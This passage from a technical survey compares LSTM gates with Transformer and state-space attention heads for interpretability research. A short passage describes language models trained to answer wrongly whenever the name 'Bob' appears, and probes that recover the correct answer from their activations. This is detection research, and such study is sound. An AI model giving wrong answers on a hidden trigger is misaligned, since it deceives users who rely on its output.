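where $a_t$ plays the part of the forget gate and $i_t$ that of the input gate. Both depend only on the layer's current input, as in the third version that Levy and colleagues tested. The content that enters is also linear in the input. Griffin and Mamba therefore resemble that stripped-down LSTM more than they resemble the original, and they rely on stacked layers to give the gates information about context.

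RWKV, also a recurrent language model, shows that adding up to 1 and having a query are separate properties. Its weights on earlier words are proportional to

$$e^{\,k_j - (t-1-j)\,w}$$

where $k_j$ comes from the earlier word and the one just before it, and $w$ is a learned rate of decay. RWKV divides by the sum, so the weights add up to 1 as they do after a softmax. But the current word has no say in how the earlier words compare with one another. It sets its own weight, and a gate like the LSTM's output gate then scales the result.

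| Model | Do the weights add up to 1? | Can a later word change the balance between two earlier words? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one unit | no | no |
| LSTM with linked gates, one unit | yes, counting the starting value | no |
| Griffin, one recurrent unit | no | no |
| RWKV, one channel | yes | no |
| Mamba, one channel | no | yes, within the limits of its $N$ state numbers |
| Attention head | yes | yes |

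### Gates on attention heads

Researchers have also moved gates in the other direction. Qiu and colleagues (2025) added sigmoid gates to the attention heads of Transformers. Unlike the gates that Voita and colleagues used for pruning, which had one setting for every sentence, a gate of this kind can depend on the input. If it multiplies the head's output at position $i$, the head computes

$$\text{output}_i = g_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad 0 < g_i < 1$$

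leaving out the final matrix $W_O$. The gate has the same place in the formula as $W$ in the table that Wolf and colleagues derive for Mamba. It multiplies every weight in row $i$ by the same number, so the query still decides how the earlier words compare, and the gate decides how much of the result to pass on.

An ordinary head cannot control the total this way, which may be why BERT's heads attend to an end-of-paragraph marker when no other token is relevant. A head with a gate could close the gate instead. Like closing the LSTM's output gate, this hides the information at that position without erasing it, since later positions can still attend to the same keys and values.

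## Why findings about gates and heads are hard to match

An LSTM cell and an attention head both add up information from earlier words with varying weights, but nobody has established that a particular Transformer head does the same job as a particular LSTM gate, such as the plural unit's forget gate in the English LSTM. Matching them is hard because gates and heads differ in size and in what their coordinates mean, and because researchers have studied them with different experiments on differently trained networks.

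### One number or a table of weights

A gate unit produces one number per word, or 14 numbers for the 14-token prompt about Mary and John. For the same prompt, a head in GPT-2 small produces a table of 105 attention weights (14 × 15 / 2) and adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each position. A gate unit in the second layer of the English LSTM has 1,301 learned weights: 650 for the first layer's output, 650 for its own layer's previous hidden activations and one constant. A GPT-2 small head has 196,608 learned weights in its four matrices, excluding constants.

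Findings about gates and heads therefore take different forms. A finding about a gate, such as "the input gate opens at the subject", relates one number to the current word. A finding about a head, such as "the head attends from the last word to a name and copies it", relates two positions and describes what passes between them. To describe this for an LSTM, a researcher has to unroll the cells of every unit involved into weighted sums.

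Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, give an idea of how many units that could be. They built a simplified gated recurrent network that computes exactly what an attention head computes without the softmax. Some of its units never forget and accumulate products of keys and values, and others hold the current query. For input vectors with $d$ entries, the most compact version needs

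$$\frac{d(d+1)}{2} + d$$

units, which is 14 for $d = 4$ and 2,144 for $d = 64$. They also trained a network with 100 units to imitate such a head with $d = 4$. They could then remove 86 of the units without changing what the network computed, which left exactly 14.

A single LSTM layer can do the same in principle. The input gate and candidate value form the products, the forget gate stays at 1, and the output gate supplies the query. But this requires a very specific setting of the weights, which training did not produce in the LSTMs that Zucchet and colleagues studied. The exact translation between gates and queries therefore holds for an LSTM constructed this way, but there is no evidence that a trained language model works like this.

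In Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, gates and heads are closer in size. *StateX* (2025) gives the equations for one of its heads. Leaving out a direct term for the current word, they amount to

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \Delta_t\, \mathbf{k}_t \mathbf{v}_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t^{\top} \mathbf{q}_t$$

where $S_t$ is a table of stored numbers. Unrolling the first equation gives

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \alpha_m\Big)\, \Delta_j\, (\mathbf{q}_t \cdot \mathbf{k}_j)\, \mathbf{v}_j$$

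In a Mamba-2 head, the weight on an earlier word is a product of gate values, as in an LSTM, multiplied by a match between query and key, as in a Transformer. Each gate value $\alpha_t$ is a single number for the whole head, whereas in the first Mamba each state number decayed at its own rate, as *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) points out. A researcher can therefore study both when a single Mamba-2 head forgets and what it retrieves, which neither an LSTM gate unit nor a Transformer head allows.

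### Which coordinates have a fixed meaning

Each gate in an LSTM multiplies one particular cell, and this ties the two together. To see how firmly, suppose someone tried to rewrite a layer so that its cells held mixtures $R\mathbf{c}_t$ of the old cells, where $R$ is an invertible matrix. The cell equation would become

$$R\mathbf{c}_t = \big(R\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{f}_t)\,R^{-1}\big) R\mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \big(R\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{i}_t)\,R^{-1}\big) R\tilde{\mathbf{c}}_t$$

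Here $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{f}_t)$ is the matrix with the forget gates on its diagonal. For the result to be an LSTM again, the matrices in brackets must also be diagonal, whatever values the gates take. That happens only if $R$ just reorders the cells and rescales each one. The tanh between cell and hidden activation rules out any rescaling except a change of sign.

Forget gate 776 in the English LSTM controls only cell 776, so a statement about that gate has a definite subject. The number 776 is arbitrary, and so is the sign of the stored value, which is negative for a plural in this unit and positive for a plural in unit 815 of the Italian LSTM.

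The entries of a query have no such anchor. Take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace every query $\mathbf{q}$ by $M\mathbf{q}$ and every key $\mathbf{k}$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{k}$. The score for each pair of positions is then

$$(M\mathbf{q}) \cdot \big((M^{-1})^{\top}\mathbf{k}\big) = \mathbf{q}^{\top} M^{\top} (M^{-1})^{\top} \mathbf{k} = \mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{k}$$

Multiplying $W_Q$ by an invertible matrix $M$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $M$ changes a head's weights but leaves its attention scores the same, so its attention pattern and output also stay the same.

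A small invented case shows what this does to labels. Let the query be (1, 2), the key at "boys" (4, 1) and the key at "near" (1, 0). The scores are 6 and 1, and a researcher might notice that the second key entry is 1 at the noun and 0 at the preposition, and call it a noun detector. Now mix with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query becomes (3, 2) and the keys become (4, −3) and (1, −1). The scores are still 6 and 1, but no single entry detects nouns any more. Zucchet and colleagues make the same point for attention without the softmax, where only the product $W_K^{\top} W_Q$ affects what the layer computes. A claim such as "query entry 12 encodes the plural" therefore depends on which of many equivalent pairs of query and key matrices the head uses. Claims about the product, such as how strongly a feature on the query side matches one on the key side, don't depend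 on that choice. The value and output matrices can also be changed together in this way without affecting the head's output.

Rotary position encoding removes most of it. Let $T_m$ be the matrix that turns each pair of entries by the angle for position $m$. The score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is $\mathbf{q}^{\top} T_{n-m}\, \mathbf{k}$, and after mixing it is

$$\mathbf{q}^{\top} M^{\top}\, T_{n-m}\, (M^{-1})^{\top} \mathbf{k}$$

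For this to equal the old score at every distance, $M^{\top}$ and $T_{n-m}$ must give the same result when multiplied in either order. Because each pair turns at its own speed, $M$ can only turn and rescale each pair separately.

Rotary encoding gives each pair of query and key entries a distinct identity, but not the individual entries within a pair. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that massive values sit at nearly the same positions in different heads of models that use this encoding. The size of a query entry is still partly arbitrary, because multiplying one pair by 10 in every query and dividing it by 10 in every key leaves all attention scores unchanged.

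Mamba-2 also fixes its query and key entries, but it does so by applying an element-wise function to them after the matrix multiplication. No change to the matrices could therefore turn the entries into general mixtures of one another. Labels for single query dimensions would be easier to defend in Mamba-2 than in GPT-2.

### What an ablation puts in the gate's place

Setting a head's output to zero removes one term from the residual stream and leaves what other heads have written. Setting a forget gate to zero erases everything its unit had stored from earlier words. The replacement value also matters. In the worked example of "the boys near the car", the forget gate is 0.05 at "boys" and 0.95 at the other three words, so replacing it with its average would set it to 0.725 instead of zero.

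| Forget gate at all four words | Cell after "car" |
|---|---|
| Its own values | 0.59 |
| 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.725, its average | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.88 |

Setting the gate to 0 removes the plural signal and leaves only a trace of the singular "car". Setting it to its average leaves about half the original signal in the cell, and setting it to 1 leaves more than the original. An experimenter could call the gate essential, helpful or harmful depending on which value they set.

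Different replacement values test different things. Replacing a gate's value with zero tests whether the unit needs its memory at all, and replacing it with the gate's overall average tests whether the gate has to change from word to word. Lu and colleagues used the gate's average at each position in the sentence, which tests only whether the gate has to respond to the particular sentence.

Earlier ablations of LSTMs set a unit to zero at every time step. Zeroing unit 776 throughout a sentence therefore doesn't separate its effects at the subject, during storage and at the verb. The experiments on the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, however, could change the signal from one head to another at the final word alone.

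Studies that use the same kind of intervention may still measure its effect on different scales. Lakretz and colleagues reported the percentage of correct verbs, while the GPT-2 study reported the difference in logits between the right name and the wrong one. If an ablation halved that difference from 3.56 to 1.78, the odds in favor of the right name would fall from about 35 to 1 to about 6 to 1, but the model would still choose correctly, so its accuracy might not drop at all. Backup heads make comparison harder still, because they can mask the effect of removing heads that the intact model relies on.

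### Components that researchers went looking for

Karpathy and colleagues picked out a few cells by eye and described what each one tracks, but their gate statistics describe a whole population, so the two kinds of finding can't be compared directly, even within one paper.

Searches built around a task have a similar problem, because they can miss other things a unit or head does. Lakretz and colleagues found the plural unit by testing 1,300 units on subject-verb agreement. Nobody knows what it does when the text has no subject whose verb is still to come. The syntax unit, 1150, also has strong weights to the gates of many other units, and at least one of BERT's heads has two roles.

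Wen and colleagues proved that one can approximate any Transformer by deleting weights from a larger Transformer with random weights. Examining a component by itself may therefore not reveal what the network computes.

Searching many heads for one that matches a gate also biases the result toward finding a match. Suppose a researcher records one number per word from each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and keeps the head that best follows a given LSTM gate over a 14-word sentence. Even if all 144 series were random, the best would typically correlate with the gate at about 0.6. A match found this way needs testing on new sentences before it counts as evidence.

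### Different text and different tokens

The English LSTM was trained on Wikipedia and reads whole words, while Gemma 2B is a far larger model that splits rarer words into pieces. An input gate that opens at the subject in a word-level network might have to open over two or three tokens in one that splits words. If a role appears in only one of the networks, any of these differences could be the cause.

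In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) compared the recurrent language model ELMo with several Transformers and suggested that the models' different training texts might explain the results. But they also found that training could not be the full explanation, because even with random weights, GPT-2 models resembled each other more than they resembled XLNet models, and vice versa.

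### Single units differ while whole layers look alike

Wu and colleagues ran all their models on the same sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, and measured similarity in several ways. They matched each neuron in a layer with the neuron in another layer whose activity correlates with it best. Neurons here are entries in a layer's output, not gates. They also predicted each neuron from all the neurons of the other layer together, and compared entire layers with a measure that is unaffected by rotating their coordinates.

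Individual neurons rarely had good counterparts in other model families. Whole layers were fairly similar, and the strongest similarities across models came from predicting a neuron in one model from a full layer of another. We would expect this if networks learn related information but spread it differently across their neurons.

A Transformer version of ELMo has the same training objective as ELMo but no recurrence. Its layers were more similar to those of the recurrent ELMo models and GPT than to those of BERT or XLNet, so the training objective seems to have had a large effect on similarity.

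Wu and colleagues could compare attention only among Transformers, because ELMo, an LSTM model, has no attention heads, and the comparison did not include its gates. They found pairs of similar heads in different Transformers, although the full sets of heads differed.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, counted how many neurons a classifier needs. They trained linear classifiers on all of a model's neurons to predict part of speech, a word's semantic category, the division of sentences into short phrases, and CCG tags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They then ranked the neurons by weight size and added them 1% at a time until a new classifier came within half a percentage point of the original accuracy.

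| Task | ELMo (3,072 neurons) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | BERT (9,984) | XLNet (9,984) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 368 (12%) | 430 (6%) | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |
| Semantic category | 307 (10%) | 716 (10%) | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |
| Phrases | 983 (32%) | 860 (12%) | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| CCG tags | 1,014 (33%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) |

Durrani and colleagues note that ELMo generally needed fewer neurons than the other models. It did need fewer on three of the tasks, but on every task it needed at least as large a share of its neurons as any other model. Whether a more "localised" network is one that needs fewer neurons or a smaller share of them is a matter of definition. Many of the gaps in the counts are also no bigger than one search step, which is about 100 neurons for BERT.

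This study also did its zeroing inside the classifier, so it shows which neurons a classifier can use but not which of them the language model uses.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, controlled better for training differences. They compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with a Mamba model of 130 million weights, both trained on the same text collection split into the same tokens. They compared features from sparse autoencoders, 24,576 per layer, rather than neurons. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature that correlated best with it over a million tokens of web text.

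| What they matched with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of a second Pythia, trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| Features of a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

The second and third rows are baselines for the first. Most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba would also appear between two Pythia models, or even between two analyses of the same Pythia model. The comparison slightly favors Mamba because its 24 layers provide twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12. When Wang and colleagues matched single neurons rather than features, they found almost no similarity.

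The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A close match on punctuation features does not imply a close match on features such as those that track an open subject-verb dependency.

Wang and colleagues then traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern such as "lamp seven oak river lamp". The state of layer 17 performed most of the induction head's function. Mamba used a short convolution, a fixed blend of neighbouring words, instead of a previous-token head. The convolution combined "lamp" and "seven" and wrote them into the state at "oak", one token later than expected. Wang and colleagues don't know the reason for the delay.

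The two models thus carry out similar steps using different components. A search of Mamba's gates for a counterpart to the previous-token head would miss it, because a convolution performs that step.

Correlated activity may also overstate how similar two networks are. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits in Mamba and a Transformer and reports a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their function, with 5% of features transferable. Features can be active on the same words but serve different purposes in the two networks, and Wang and colleagues measured only their activity.

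### Transformer methods on recurrent models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three existing methods on Mamba and RWKV. One method adds a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. In models with around three billion weights, it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, a Transformer trained on the same text. Another method decodes a next-token prediction from every layer. These predictions improved steadily with depth in Mamba and RWKV, as they do in Transformers.

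The last test used models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared, to see whether a classifier could still read the right answer from their activations. With a classifier based on a simple difference of averages, the ranking score (0.5 is guessing) was 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM. For another method, the summary lists only 0.52 for BTLM, but the figures for the separate datasets average 0.71, so Mamba's apparent advantage there is probably a mistake.

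These methods work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV share with Transformers. The two-layer English LSTM has no residual stream, so we can infer little about LSTMs from the methods' success. Paulo and colleagues also added vectors to the recurrent state, the part most like an LSTM's cells, and this changed behaviour too. Adding vectors to both the residual stream and the recurrent state at once had less effect than the sum of the separate effects. The researchers did not test any circuit methods.

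In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) looked for components that behave like heads. They describe two roles involved in answering multiple-choice questions. A gather head condenses each option into that option's last token, and an aggregate head at the end of the prompt collects these summaries to find the letter of the right option.

To isolate a pair of attention heads, researchers removed the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, stopping just before accuracy collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They then kept only one head in each of the last two remaining layers and removed those two heads in turn.

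| Heads left in the last two layers | MMLU | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU. Scores did not drop on the knowledge tasks, which are scored on whole answers instead of letters. These results are clear evidence of what the two heads do in the cut-down model. They are weaker evidence that the full Llama depends on those heads, because the experiment had already removed the later layers and neighbouring heads that might have served as backups.

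Bick and colleagues found the same two jobs in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model. Both models' weights over earlier tokens were smoother than a Transformer's, and both needed more heads to do the job. Replacing one such head with an attention head raised the MMLU score more than adding attention anywhere else. Llamba is weaker evidence of agreement than Falcon-Mamba because its developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer.

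Bick and colleagues cite other researchers who reached the opposite conclusion, that Transformers and state-space models (the family that includes Mamba) retrieve information in different ways. Those researchers trained models of up to three layers on artificial tasks. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in models and tasks, which is plausible but untested.

### Gate units and heads side by side

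No published study appears to compare individual LSTM gate units directly with Transformer attention heads. *Crossmodal Attentive Skill Learner* (2017) comes closest, with a game-playing agent that has both attention and an LSTM. The attention weights divide the agent's input between sound and images. In one episode, the agent gave weight to the sound from early on, but it contributed almost nothing to the forget and input gates until the sixth step. Then the average forget gate fell and the average input gate rose, so the LSTM overwrote much of its memory. An input can therefore receive attention without the gates responding to it. But the plots average the gates over all the cells, and the attention chooses between two senses rather than among positions, as a Transformer head does.

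In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) avoided comparing an LSTM with a full Transformer, which they wrote would be "far more challenging". They instead compared an LSTM with a network that adds a single attention head to LSTM layers. They trained both kinds of network on the same Wikipedia text, once in English and once in Dutch, with 650 units per layer and a vocabulary limited to 50,000 words. They then measured how much the subject contributed to the right and wrong verb forms in templates like those of Lakretz and colleagues.

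The English and Dutch results were similar, but the LSTM and the attention network differed consistently, with incorrect attributions for plural subjects. Attention may not be the reason, because the attention network also has layer normalisation and extra feed-forward layers, and its perplexity was about 5% lower. The attribution method also treats the two networks differently. It averages over the orders in which inputs can arrive for the LSTM's gates, but for the softmax it credits the chosen phrase as if it always came first.

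### Comparisons that would hold up

Agreement is the best task to start with, because researchers have already run closely related templates on LSTMs and on GPT-2. Choosing between two names is another candidate, since *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) studies that task in a recurrent model. The networks should learn from the same text, split into the same tokens. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) goes further and changes only one part of the network, replacing a Transformer's attention block with a Mamba-2 block. With this change, the test loss comes much closer to that of ordinary attention than it does with linear attention. Using an LSTM layer instead would let researchers compare gates and heads in otherwise identical networks. The paper compares only accuracy, so researchers would still have to examine the networks' internals.

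Exchanging activations between two sentences avoids the trouble with zeros and averages, because the network itself produces every value. In an LSTM, the experiment runs "the boy near the car" and "the boys near the car", then gives the second sentence the gate values of the first while keeping its own candidate values. The reverse exchanges the candidate values and keeps the gate values, and each time the experimenter measures how much of the verb's lead moves. In a Transformer, the matching experiment exchanges the attention patterns while keeping the values, and then does the reverse. Both experiments measure how much of the grammatical number signal lies in the routing and how much in the content, as a share of the same lead.

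The result would probably differ between LSTMs. In the English network, the input gates of the singular and plural units open for different subjects, so exchanging gates should have an effect. In the Italian network, unit 815 stores both singular and plural, and its input gate opens for either, so the candidate values should account for nearly all of the change.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists tracing causal effects across state updates as an open question for Mamba and RWKV. The path method of Lu and colleagues already does this for an LSTM, one step at a time, and could serve as a template. With any method, researchers would need several training runs of each design, as Wang and colleagues had with their second Pythia, because two LSTMs that differ only in their random initialization divide number and gender among different units. A difference between a gate and a head means little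 unless it is larger than the difference between runs of the same design.
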